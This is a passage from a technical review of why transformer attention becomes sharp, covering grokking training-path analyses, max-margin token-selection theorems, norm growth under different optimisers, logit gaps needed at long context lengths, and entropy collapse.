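Xu also rescaled every snapshot's displacement to the same length, and the agreement persists. The first two components then held about 71–72% and 12%, compared with about 70% and 13% for a random walk with 50 snapshots rescaled the same way.

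Xu's evidence that this direction comes from the optimiser has a similar problem. The changes in the weights over successive 200-step intervals lined up with the main direction, with cosines of roughly 0.15 to 0.32 early in training, while the gradients of single batches did not line up with it at all. But the main direction was computed from those same 200-step changes. For 50 perpendicular changes of equal length, the average squared cosine with that direction has to be 1/50, or a typical cosine of 0.14. A random vector that played no part in the calculation would have a cosine close to zero. So a random walk would show the same contrast, though with a somewhat lower peak.

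This doesn't mean that the language model's training was a random walk. The main directions of the early and late parts of the run had a cosine of 0.32, whereas a random walk would have given a value near zero because the two parts share no steps. This is better evidence of persistent movement than the 81%, and it suggests that the direction of movement turns by about 71 degrees as training proceeds.

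The 81% baseline also applies to *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, where Xu again did not subtract the mean. The first component's share was 55–59% for the query and key matrices of two-task models and 49–56% for the attention matrices of a three-task model. These paths are less concentrated than a random walk with equal steps would be, although Xu calls them strongly low-dimensional.

In the same paper, Xu reports that the final solutions occupy only 4 to 8 principal directions of the path. This can't establish how many dimensions a solution needs, because the straight line from the initial weights to the final weights has only one dimension and contains the final model exactly.

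The shape of the path depends on the optimiser, which is a more useful finding for the question of sharp attention. Xu's language model followed a multi-dimensional path under AdamW but stayed almost on a straight line under SGD, even at matched validation loss. The modular-addition study used SGD and the later papers mostly used AdamW, so their dimension counts aren't directly comparable, and the later results alone can't confirm the earlier ones.

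### Whether the later papers measure attention

The grokking papers track the weights, the loss-landscape curvature and the accuracy, but not attention entropy, top-1 weight or logit gaps. The closest they come to measuring attention is analysing the singular values of W_Q and W_K. In one Dyck run, the three largest singular values of W_Q began nearly equal, at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001, so the matrix had become almost rank one without its largest singular value growing. Xu found that on both Dyck and SCAN this separation came mostly after the model had generalised, and attributed it to continued weight decay. It is unknown whether attention became sharper, because that also depends on W_K and the token vectors.

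In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, scaling a trained model's weights up or down by only 5% destroyed its performance. This bears indirectly on saturation, because 5% larger logits would barely change a saturated head's attention. But the scaling applies to all the weights, not just the queries and keys, so the damage may well have come from elsewhere in the network.

The arithmetic models would be a poor place to look for sharp attention in any case. Their inputs are just two tokens, the numbers a and b, so the entropy of attention can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The model needs both numbers to compute the answer, so there is no filler to ignore, whereas attention in the original 32-token task mainly had to ignore filler.

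## Theory of training: why gradient descent pushes attention towards hard selection

There are theoretical reasons to expect attention to saturate along fixed routing directions, although Xu's curves can't show that it does. For simple models with one attention layer, several groups have proved that under gradient descent the attention parameters settle on a direction and grow along it without limit, so attention approaches hard selection. This is the strongest support for the growth reading. However, the proofs rely on conditions that ordinary transformers don't meet, and they don't limit the number of directions to three or four.

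### Saturated networks

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, describe the end point of unlimited growth as a *saturated network*. If f(x; θ) is a network's output for input x and parameters θ, the saturated version is

sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; cθ) as c → ∞,

wherever this limit exists. In a single head with fixed token vectors, multiplying W_Q and W_K by c multiplies every logit by c². Write s* for the highest logit in a row. Token j's weight becomes

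exp(−c²(s* − sⱼ)) / Σᵢ exp(−c²(s* − sᵢ)).

As c grows, the terms for tokens below s* shrink to zero, while each token at s* contributes 1, so if m tokens tie for the top score, each one's weight approaches 1/m. For example, logits of 3, 3 and 1 give weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which approach 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as c grows.

A head whose logits are all equal is also saturated by this definition, although its attention is uniform. Saturation here means insensitivity to scale, which can occur with both very sharp and very diffuse attention.

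Merrill and colleagues prove that a network approaches its saturated version if all its parameters grow at the same rate, up to constant factors. Exact ties are fragile because this growth can also amplify a tiny difference between two nearly tied tokens into a large one. The result assumes that the parameters grow and does not explain why training would make them do so.

### A two-token example

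Take a head that chooses between two tokens, one of which is better for the task. Let θ be the distance the parameters have moved in the direction that favours the better token, and let Δ be the difference between the two keys in that direction. The logit gap is θΔ and the better token's weight is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θΔ)). If the loss falls linearly with p, gradient descent with small steps gives

dθ/dt = Δ·p(1−p),

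where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The factor p(1−p) is the slope that fades as attention saturates. It never reaches zero, so θ never stops growing. Once p is close to 1, the slope is about exp(−θΔ), and the solution is θ ≈ ln(Δ²t)/Δ, or (ln t)/Δ plus a constant.

If θ starts at 0, the gap g satisfies 2g + 2 sinh g = Δ²t exactly. For Δ = 1, this gives the following.

| Logit gap | Better token's weight | Training time t |
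|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 63 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 415 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2,997 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,046 |

Late in training, each further 2 units of gap takes about seven times as long as the last.

If the head learns a whole vector w and token j's logit is w·kⱼ, the update is p(1−p)(k₁ − k₂). Only the update's length changes during training, so k₁ − k₂ is a fixed routing direction in weight space. But w can take a very long time to line up with this direction, because the updates never change the part of w perpendicular to it. If that part has length 5, w is still 27 degrees off at t = 22,046, long after attention has become sharp.

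The loss in this example keeps falling as p approaches 1. If a task instead needs a 70/30 mixture, with a squared error of (p − 0.7)², training stops at a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. In Xu's addition task, where a head collects four marked numbers, widening the score gap between the marked numbers and the filler continues to lower the loss, but widening the gaps among the four does not.

Real training also involves many examples, whose gradients point in different directions. Suppose a second pair of tokens has keys that differ by 2 instead of 1, in a direction perpendicular to the first pair's. At first the second pair supplies twice as much gradient, so w moves at 63 degrees to the first pair's direction. The second pair's gap then becomes larger, its slope shrinks, and the first pair's share of the gradient grows. Solving the equations for both pairs gives an angle of 42 degrees when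 the first pair's better token has a weight of 0.88, 34 degrees at 0.98 and 30 degrees at 0.9997. In the limit the angle is 27 degrees, where the two gaps grow at the same rate.

So most of the turning in this example happens while attention is sharpening. "Growth along a settled direction" describes only the late period, when little sharpening remains. In Xu's account, the directions settle first and attention then sharpens along them, but even this simple model doesn't reproduce that order.

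### Max-margin token selection

The limiting direction in the two-pair example is the solution of a support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible margin. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves theorems about this connection. Its model sorts sequences into two classes. Training adjusts a single vector w, which acts as the query, while the keys and values stay fixed. A token's score is how far that token alone would push the output towards the correct label.

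Choose one token α from each training sequence. The support vector problem is to

minimise ‖w‖ subject to w·(k_α − kⱼ) ≥ 1 for every sequence and every other token j in it.

The solution is the shortest vector that gives every chosen token a logit gap of at least 1. For a given length, its direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Gradient descent favours this direction because the pairs with the smallest gaps have the largest slopes, so they contribute most to the late updates.

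The theorems assume sufficiently small steps and a smooth, strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic, exponential or linear loss. If each sequence has one best token and all its other tokens have equal scores, the length of w goes to infinity from any starting point. With only one training sequence, the direction of w also converges to the max-margin direction for the best token.

With more sequences and arbitrary scores, the guarantee is only local. The chosen tokens need to outscore only their closest rivals, the tokens whose gap in the solution is exactly 1. If w starts long enough and close enough to that solution's direction, its direction converges to the solution's. A head can therefore settle on a second-best token. If the best token's logit is far below the chosen token's, its attention weight is exponentially small, so its higher score barely affects the gradient.

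Gradient descent can also converge to a direction that is neither globally nor locally optimal. In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) ran it on random problems, each with five sequences of five tokens, using 500 problems for each of several token vector dimensions. They sorted the outcomes into global, local and "not local". The share of global outcomes approached 100% as the dimension grew.

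Even when training converges, it can be slow. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) proves a logarithmic rate for ordinary gradient descent and a family of related algorithms when they converge to a locally optimal selection. An earlier analysis by Vasudeva and colleagues found a faster, polynomial rate.

### Training the embeddings and values as well

In a real model, the tokens' vectors change during training too. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) partly account for this in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* by training the embeddings for one step of gradient descent, freezing them, and then training the query vector to convergence. That one step already moves each token's embedding along the output direction, in proportion to how much more often the token appears with one label than with the other.

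Their theorem covers data in which each sequence has exactly one informative token, meaning one that occurs with only one label, while the other tokens occur equally often with both. The query vector's length then goes to infinity. If its direction converges, the limit is a max-margin direction that selects all the informative tokens, rather than one that misses some. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this one doesn't require training to start near the solution. Some irrelevant tokens can still tie with the informative ones unless the data satisfy a further condition.

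The theorem's sufficient condition also requires embeddings with more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions, even for two sequences of two tokens. Much smaller models may behave the same way, but the evidence for realistic sizes is experimental. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two-layer models trained on film and restaurant reviews.

Training the value vectors together with the attention logits can make attention sharp even when the task doesn't need it. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) study a model whose output is an attention-weighted sum of value vectors, with both the vectors and the logits trained on a task that uniform attention could solve. Each value vector improves in proportion to the attention it receives, and each logit rises if its value vector is more useful than the weighted average. A token with a small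 initial lead therefore gains both attention and usefulness. They prove that, under logistic loss, attention converges to that one token.

Under squared error, attention generally stops sharpening before it concentrates on a single token, because the error shrinks so quickly that the total push on the logits is finite. In experiments, replacing softmax with a sigmoid for each token removed the sharpening, because the tokens no longer compete for a fixed total of attention.

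Varre and colleagues also trained a one-layer, one-head classifier on sequences in which each token alone was enough to determine the label. Changing a single token could easily reverse its prediction, as one would expect if attention had concentrated on a few tokens. So sharp attention on a token doesn't prove that the task required it, which is a problem for the selection reading.

When the queries and keys are trained together with the values, their relative learning speeds also affect how sharp attention becomes. In the model of *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026), common tokens cancel out on average, and the output depends on the strength of the values multiplied by the total attention on distinctive tokens. Increasing either factor can lower the loss, and attention becomes sharper when the queries and keys learn faster.

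### Full query-key matrices and the number of directions

Real heads learn a matrix rather than a single query vector. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh et al.) shows that the bias depends on how this matrix is parameterised. Training the query-key matrix W as one block favours the W with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared singular values) among those that score every chosen token at least 1 above its competitors. Training W_Q and W_K separately, as real models do, favours the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) under the same constraint, which tends to leave fewer singular values above zero.

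Separate training makes each singular value a product of two learned numbers. The gradient for each number contains the other as a factor, so an already strong direction grows faster than a weak one when the loss has the same gradient with respect to both singular values.

For separate matrices, they prove their result for the best solution as the permitted norm increases, which is a proxy for gradient descent. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, analyse the training itself and confirm the nuclear-norm result. Their proof requires that the two matrices be diagonal or start out aligned with the data, that the limiting direction exist, and that the queries and keys have at least as many components as the token vectors. The original transformer doesn't meet the last condition.

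These results don't imply a small, fixed number of routing directions. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the rank of the solution is at most n, where n is the number of training sequences. In Sheen and colleagues' aligned case, the rank equals n because the best tokens of different sequences are perpendicular, so each needs its own direction in activation space.

The theorems don't predict Xu's count of three or four dimensions for the training path either. Once the matrix settles on a direction in weight space, it moves in a straight line, which has only one dimension. The other dimensions must come from the earlier period when its direction was still changing, from noise, or from other parts of the network, and the theorems don't determine how many there are.

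In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) extend the max-margin result to squared error, using a retrieval task. The last vector in a sequence of random vectors matches an earlier one, and the model must output the vector that comes after that earlier one. They train only the merged query-key matrix and fix the rest of the model at the correct solution. If the loss goes to zero and several further conditions hold, the matrix's direction converges to the max-margin solution and its norm grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

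The factor of 1/2 also appears in the two-token example. If the loss is (1−p)², the gradient has an extra factor of 1−p, so it decays like exp(−2θΔ) and θ grows like (ln t)/(2Δ).

Squared error can also have a perfect solution at finite norm, where the norm would stop growing. Gonon and colleagues prove that, for their random data, such a solution almost never exists when the vectors have enough dimensions. In some experiments, though, the cosine with the predicted direction reached only 0.8 to 0.95, an angle of 18 to 37 degrees. They couldn't tell whether those runs were converging slowly or had settled on another direction.

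### Weight decay and Adam

Weight decay removes the unlimited growth. In the two-token example it changes the equation to

dθ/dt = Δ·p(1−p) − λθ,

and θ stops where the two terms balance. With Δ = 1, decay strengths λ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 stop the gap at 1.5, 3.3 and 5.2, where the better token's weight is 0.82, 0.97 and 0.995. Attention can still become quite sharp, but how sharp depends on λ and Δ. The divergence theorems likewise give no guarantee of saturation in models that normalise their queries and keys, since this puts a ceiling on the logits.

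Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay, changes both the speed and the direction. It rescales each parameter's step, which offsets much of the slowdown from saturation. In a related comparison, Tarzanagh and colleagues found that dividing each gradient by its length made attention select a single token sooner than ordinary gradient descent did.

A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by a fixed step. With steps of 0.001, the gap in the two-token example reaches 8 after 8,000 steps, whereas gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 needs about 3 million. In the example with two pairs, the sign method moves equally fast along both directions, so w stays at 45 degrees instead of turning towards 27. The routing direction therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the data. Real Adam behaves somewhere between the sign method and gradient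 descent, because noise in the gradients makes its steps smaller and less regular.

The existing proofs about Adam don't cover attention. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves margin results for linear models and lists self-attention as future work. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that the parameters converge in direction, and covers networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the parameters. Softmax breaks this scaling, as Sheen and colleagues point out.

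Under the sign approximation, a parameter that AdamW always pushes in the same direction stops growing at 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. At the common setting of λ = 0.01, this limit is 100, far above the usual size of a weight. Merrill and colleagues found that norms still grew at this setting in small language models, while much stronger decay could prevent growth. But they trained these models for only one pass through the data. At a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter takes on the order of 100,000 steps to approach the limit, so such short runs can't show whether growth eventually stops.

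### Norm growth in trained models

Merrill and colleagues also measured norm growth and saturation in larger models, all several years old. Across 104 training checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, the parameter norm grew in proportion to √t, where t is now the number of training steps. The cosine between successive checkpoints quickly approached 1, which they took as a sign that the parameters were converging in direction.

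A random walk would produce both curves, so neither is evidence of directed growth. The walk's distance from its start grows as √t, and the cosine between its 50th and 51st equally spaced positions is √(50/51), or about 0.99.

A third measurement counts against the idea that T5's parameters grew along a fixed direction. If they had, its updates should have pointed increasingly in the direction of the parameters, but the cosine between the two rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly 0. Updates perpendicular to the parameters increase their norm by Pythagoras's theorem, so steps of roughly constant size make the norm grow as √t. Merrill and colleagues conclude that this explanation fits T5 better than growth along a fixed direction.

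Attention could still have saturated. If the query and key matrices grow in random directions, typical logits also grow, and attention becomes sharper without any fixed routing direction. The T5 norms therefore support the hypothesis of norm growth, but not the separate hypothesis of saturation along a few directions.

To test for saturation more directly, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all of a model's parameters by 1,000 and compared each layer's output before and after. The cosine similarity in the last layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but 0.65 for RoBERTa, whose second-to-last layer reached 0.94. BERT scored lower than T5 and XLNet. Untrained versions scored about 0, except T5. Small models with 38 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia or newspaper text, reached 1.00.

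This test covers whole layers, so it can't isolate attention. A layer's output might keep its direction for reasons unrelated to the attention weights, and the untrained T5 also scored above 0, which suggests that the architecture contributes to the score. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that the model still works. Xu's multi-task grokking models lost their accuracy after only a 5% change in scale.

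Tarzanagh and colleagues trained an image classifier, ViT-base, for 400 epochs. In its last layer, attention concentrated on fewer patches of the image as the norm of the query-key matrix grew. The theory predicts this association, but they did no run with the norm held fixed, so both quantities could have changed together for another reason.

Merrill and colleagues also scaled up the parameter values of small models trained on newspaper text and counted how many positions each head attended to. Most heads attended to either about 1 position or about 41, the average number available. The first group fits the max-margin theory. The second group attends uniformly, which is possible after such a large rescaling only if the logits were almost exactly equal beforehand, so training had left hardly any logit gaps in those heads for parameter growth to widen.

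## Theory of the scores: what spectrum and how large a gap sharp attention needs

The max-margin theorems let the logit gap grow without limit, but they don't settle how wide it has to be for attention to count as sharp. That depends on how many tokens compete. If one of n tokens leads and the other n − 1 are tied at g below it, the leader's weight is p = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1). Solving for the gap gives

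g = ln[p(n − 1) / (1 − p)].

| Tokens in the row | Gap for 50% of the weight | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| 128,000 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

Doubling the number of tokens adds about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the required gap, whatever the target weight. A gap of 5.6 gives the target token 90% of the weight among 32 tokens, but only 0.2% among 128,000.

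In real text, the competing tokens have different logits. Those with logits far below the rest add little to the softmax sum, so a long text with only 31 serious competitors behaves like a short one. If the competitors' logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ well below √(2 ln n), the higher ones contribute disproportionately to the sum, and the top token's logit has to be a further σ²/2 above their average. With σ = 2 and 128,000 tokens, the gap needed for 90% of the attention rises from 14 to 16.

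### Bounded logits and long texts

If all of a head's logits lie between −a and a, the gap between any two is at most 2a, so the largest weight is at most 1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−2a)). For any fixed a, this bound falls to zero as n grows. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. If the weights are computed by applying a smooth positive function to the logits and dividing by the sum over the row, and the function doesn't depend on the number of tokens, then every weight lies between C₁/n and C₂/n for some constants C₁ and C₂. For softmax, C₂ is exp(2‖q‖‖k‖/√d), where ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the query and key, so longer vectors delay the decline but don't prevent it.

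How soon this matters depends on the angles between the vectors as well as their lengths. A query and a key with 64 components of variance 1 each have a length of about 8, so their logit can't exceed about 8 × 8 / √64 = 8. If the favoured key points in the same direction as the query and all the other keys point in the opposite direction, the gap is 16 and the favoured key can still get 98.6% of the weight among 128,000 tokens. If the other keys are perpendicular to the query, as unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions roughly are, the gap is 8 and the favoured key gets 2.3% of the weight among 128,000 tokens, compared with 99% among 32.

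The experiments in the paper add little to the proof. Mudarisov and colleagues fed *War and Peace* to GPT-2, summed the context vectors of the five most-attended tokens, and added up the distances from this sum to every other token's attention-weighted vector. The total grew linearly with the length of the text. But it has one term per unselected token, and because those tokens' weights are tiny, each term is roughly the length of the sum. The total would therefore grow about linearly whichever tokens received the most attention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) gives a more informative result. In LLaMA-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, selected tokens were easiest to separate from the rest when there were few of them.

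One remedy is to make the logits grow with the length of the text. Multiplying them all by ln n turns exp(g) into n^g, so the leader's weight becomes

p = n^g / (n^g + n − 1).

As n grows, the leader's weight tends to 1 if g is above 1 and to 0 if g is below 1. At g = 1.5, the leader has 85% of the weight among 32 tokens and 99.7% among 128,000, while at g = 0.5 its weight falls from 15% to 0.3%. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model with a similar phase transition, governed by the scaling factor. Such scaling can keep a head sharp at any length, but only if its original gap is above the threshold.

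### Relative weights

A head's weight on one token can be small and still be larger than its weights on other tokens. *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry*, an ICML 2026 paper, measures attention weights relative to one another instead of as shares of the total. Under idealised conditions, long text alone doesn't make these relative differences vanish. Under less ideal conditions, the logits do need rescaling, and the paper works out by how much.

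Aitchison geometry is a way of analysing data whose parts add up to a fixed total, such as the percentages of minerals in a rock. It uses the logarithms of ratios between the parts. For softmax weights, these log-ratios are differences between logits, since ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ. The Aitchison distance between two rows of attention is therefore the ordinary distance between their logits after subtracting each row's mean. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) sets out some consequences. Changing the temperature (the number that divides all the logits before the softmax) raises the weights to a power and rescales them, which multiplies all the log-ratios by the same constant. Dropping an attention sink and rescaling the remaining weights leaves the ratios among them unchanged. The full distance is undefined if any weight is exactly zero, as it is for masked tokens.

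In the example with a gap of 5.6, the leader has 279 times the weight of any rival, whether there are 32 tokens or 128,000. But the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the rivals' contributions add up. Suppose the value vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. The length of the rivals' total then grows like the square root of their number, and the leader's contribution is about 279/√(n − 1) times as long, where n is the number of tokens. That is 50 times as long among 32 tokens, but only 0.78 times as long among 128,000. A later layer could enlarge this output, but it would enlarge the rivals' contribution along with the leader's.

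The whole output also shrinks. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) proves that for independent tokens whose value vectors average to zero, the variance of each output component vanishes as the text gets longer. The Aitchison results are therefore consistent with the bounds of Mudarisov and colleagues. They show that a head can still rank tokens clearly at lengths where its attention is no longer sharp.

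### Entropy and the size of the logits

For a fixed number of tokens, making the logits larger always sharpens attention unless they are all equal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves this by differentiating the entropy H with respect to temperature. In terms of a factor c that multiplies every logit, the result is

dH/dc = −c · Var_p(s),

where Var_p(s) is the variance of the original logits, with each token counted in proportion to its attention weight. In a saturated head this variance is close to zero.

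Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, show how low the entropy can go for a given size of the matrices. Let X hold the T token vectors, one per row, and let σ now be the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of the query-key matrix times the spectral norm of XXᵀ. With β = exp(−σ√(T/(T−1))), the entropy of every row satisfies

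H ≥ ln(1 + (T−1)β) + σ√(T(T−1)) β / (1 + (T−1)β).

The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one token leads and all the others are tied at σ√(T/(T−1)) below it. A row's logit vector has length at most σ, and this arrangement gives the lowest entropy of any logit vector of length σ. For large σ, the lower bound falls roughly like Tσ·exp(−σ). Zhai and colleagues omit the division by √d, which can be absorbed into the query-key matrix.

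This floor is exact for some inputs, but it can be far below the entropy of a typical head. Take 1,000 tokens whose vectors have 512 independent components of variance 1. The spectral norm of XXᵀ is about 2,900, so a query-key matrix with a spectral norm of 0.01 gives σ ≈ 29 and an entropy floor of about five billionths of a nat. But if the matrix is unrelated to the tokens, its logits have a standard deviation of at most 0.23, and the entropy is about 6.9 nats, which is almost uniform attention. A large σ therefore allows very sharp attention but doesn't guarantee it. The bound also depends only on the matrix's largest singular value, so it can't distinguish a head with one strong direction from a head with 64.

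Zhai and colleagues also changed the scale directly, which is better evidence that it matters. While training ViT-B/16, an image classifier, they cut the attention temperature from 1 to 0.1. This multiplies all the logits by 10 without changing any direction in the query-key matrix. When they made the cut at epoch 10, attention entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the drop was milder and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than without the change. So scale alone can sharpen attention, at least when it increases this abruptly.

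### Logit variance

In entropy collapse, attention becomes nearly one-hot and training often fails. *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) attributes this collapse to the variance of the logits within a row. Hong and Lee prove that if the N logits are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the entropy is about ln N − (N−1)σ²/(2N) for small σ and decreases as σ² grows. They also drew 200 such logits at each of four values of σ.

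| Standard deviation of the logits | Entropy (nats) | exp(H), roughly the number of tokens attended to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 134 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 1 |

These figures come from single draws, so they would vary. They agree with a standard result from statistical physics that, for normally distributed scores, a few tokens receive most of the attention once σ exceeds about √(2 ln N). This threshold is about 3.3 for 200 tokens and 4.9 for 128,000. Random logits can therefore produce sharp attention without any learned preference if they are spread widely enough.

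But variance determines the entropy only if the shape of the logit distribution is also known. If one of 200 tokens has a logit 10 above the other 199, which are tied, it gets 99% of the weight and the entropy is 0.10 nats. If its logit is 10 below the others instead, the entropy is 5.29 nats, nearly the maximum, although the variance is 0.50 in both cases. By Hong and Lee's approximation, normally distributed logits with this variance would have an entropy of about 5.05 nats. A head that picks out one relevant token can thus be very sharp at a variance that would leave attention almost uniform if the logits were random.

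In their training runs on a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters and on a small attention-only model, entropy fell as logit variance rose, and gradients grew sharply as attention collapsed. This is compatible with the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax, which affect W_Q and W_K, because the gradient for the layer's inputs also passes through the attention weights themselves. Hong and Lee cite an upper bound on this input gradient that includes the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which is 1 when attention is uniform and √N when every row is one-hot. The larger bound allows larger gradients but doesn't guarantee them.

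### Equal eigenvalues and few directions

Neither the spectral norm nor the logit variance measures how many directions a head uses. *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024) considers the whole set of eigenvalues. Its theorem concerns nearly the opposite of a matrix dominated by a few directions, and attention that is "localised" in the paper's sense needn't be sharp, though the title might suggest otherwise.

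Their condition requires the eigenvalues of the product of the query-key matrix and the covariance of the token steps to have a small variance around a nonzero mean, so the eigenvalues are nearly equal. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all equal and nonzero has full rank, so every direction contributes to the scores. If instead one eigenvalue is large and the rest are zero, the variance is the largest possible for non-negative eigenvalues with that mean.

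Bao and colleagues define localisation using a simplified softmax, which replaces each weight with a straight-line approximation cut off at 0 and 1. A token's *signal propagation probability* is the probability that its approximate weight lies between 0 and 1 before the cutoff, so that small changes in its logit still change its weight. Attention is localised if this probability is high for only a few tokens. A token whose approximate weight is well above 1 therefore counts as blocked, as does one whose weight is well below 0.

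This has a strange effect in the main theorem of Bao and colleagues, which assumes that token vectors follow a random walk through the text. Later tokens are more similar to the last one, so they also have higher logits on average when the eigenvalues have a positive mean. Let r be the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the temperature. In the limit they study, with r above 2, signals pass only through tokens between the middle of the text and a point 1/r of the text's length later. At r = 5.12, one of their examples, this stretch runs from 50% to about 70% of the way through. Tokens after that have weights cut off at 1, so the definition leaves them out, although they would typically receive the most attention under an ordinary softmax.

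Localisation and sharpness differ, as measurements of attention entropy confirm. Bao and colleagues simulated 40-token random walks and varied the eigenvalues' mean and spread. With the mean at 0.04, the average entropy was 4.13 at the smallest spread and 0.07 at the largest, so nearly equal eigenvalues went with diffuse attention. (The unit is presumably bits, since 4.13 exceeds ln 40 = 3.69, the maximum in nats.) Raising the mean to 0.25 at the smallest spread, which makes localisation stronger, reduced the entropy to 1.37. Of the two conditions for localisation, a small spread therefore raised entropy while a larger mean lowered it.

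They also trained one-layer language models on Wikipedia articles with one penalty on the size of the query-key matrix and another that held the sum of its eigenvalues near 1. When the second penalty was stronger, the eigenvalue scale was smaller, attention entropy was higher and predictions were better. The higher entropy again suggests that equal eigenvalues don't cause sharp attention, but because the scale also changed, it is hard to isolate the effect of the eigenvalues' relative sizes.

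Two query-key matrices with the same average eigenvalue illustrate what the spectrum controls. Both are applied to 32 tokens whose vectors have 64 independent components of variance 1. The first matrix is the identity. The second is 64vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector, so its scores depend only on the tokens' components along v.

| | Identity | 64vvᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 64 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues | 64 ones | one 64 and 63 zeros |
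| Variance of the eigenvalues | 0 | 63 |
| Where a token attends | itself | one of two tokens |

With the identity matrix and division by √64, a token's logit with itself is about 8, while its logits with the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it puts about 98% of its attention on itself. With the rank-one matrix, the logit is 8 times the product of the two tokens' components along v. Tokens with a positive component therefore attend most to the token with the largest component, and those with a negative component to the token with the most negative one. A token with a component of 1 typically puts about 96% of its attention on the token with the largest component.

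Both matrices produce sharp attention, so we can't tell from sharpness how many directions a head uses. The number of directions limits which tokens can get the highest logit. A query gives its highest logit to the key that lies furthest in the query's direction. A key inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them) is never furthest in any direction, so no query can select it. On a line, a query can select only the two end points, though a head may still attend to them very sharply. In 64 dimensions, 32 random keys are all corners of the hull, so some query can select each one.

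Random matrices are a third case. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyses a single attention layer without the division by √d. As the dimension grows, the identity matrix makes each token attend to itself, while an unstructured matrix makes each token attend to one randomly chosen token. Sharp attention can also occur before training has saturated any routing directions. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) identifies entropy collapse as one result of a badly chosen initialisation.

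Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, observed counterparts of the identity and rank-one cases in real training. In "benign collapse", the attention matrix is almost the identity, and the squared singular values of the query-key matrix are fairly even. In "malignant collapse", the attention matrix is sparse and low-rank, and a few of the squared singular values make up most of their sum. They call this "spectral energy concentration", which is almost the reverse of what Bao and colleagues mean by "concentration". Entropy is near zero in both cases, but only malignant collapse usually makes the model crash.

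The two attention matrices also scale gradients differently, which may help explain the crash. Any attention matrix with N one-hot rows has a Frobenius norm of √N. Its spectral norm, the most it can lengthen a vector, is 1 if the matrix is the identity but √N if all the rows select the same token, because the gradients from all N outputs then add up at that token. But the singular values also grew. In one image classifier that Qi and colleagues trained without gradually increasing the learning rate, the largest singular value of the query-key matrix shot up to about 200,000 as training failed, so we can't tell from this run which effects came from having few directions and which from the size of the singular values.

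### When the token vectors concentrate

Sharp attention can also cause low dimension, by changing the token vectors as they pass through the layers. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an idealised trained model with no MLPs and the same fixed weights in every layer. Normalisation keeps every token vector on a sphere. Depth is treated as continuous time t, and a smooth distribution represents infinitely many tokens. A factor β multiplies all the logits, so a large β, or low temperature, means sharp attention.

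With infinitely many tokens, no single token can hold a noticeable share of the weight, so sharp attention here means that each query attends to a small region of the sphere. In the limit of infinite β, a token at x attends to the point in the direction of Bᵀx, where B is the query-key matrix, and the layer moves x towards VBᵀx, where V is the value matrix. Repeating this step favours the eigenvectors of VBᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, much as repeatedly multiplying x by VBᵀ would.

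Alcalde and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches the projection of the initial tokens onto this top eigenspace. Their bound on the remaining distance has the form

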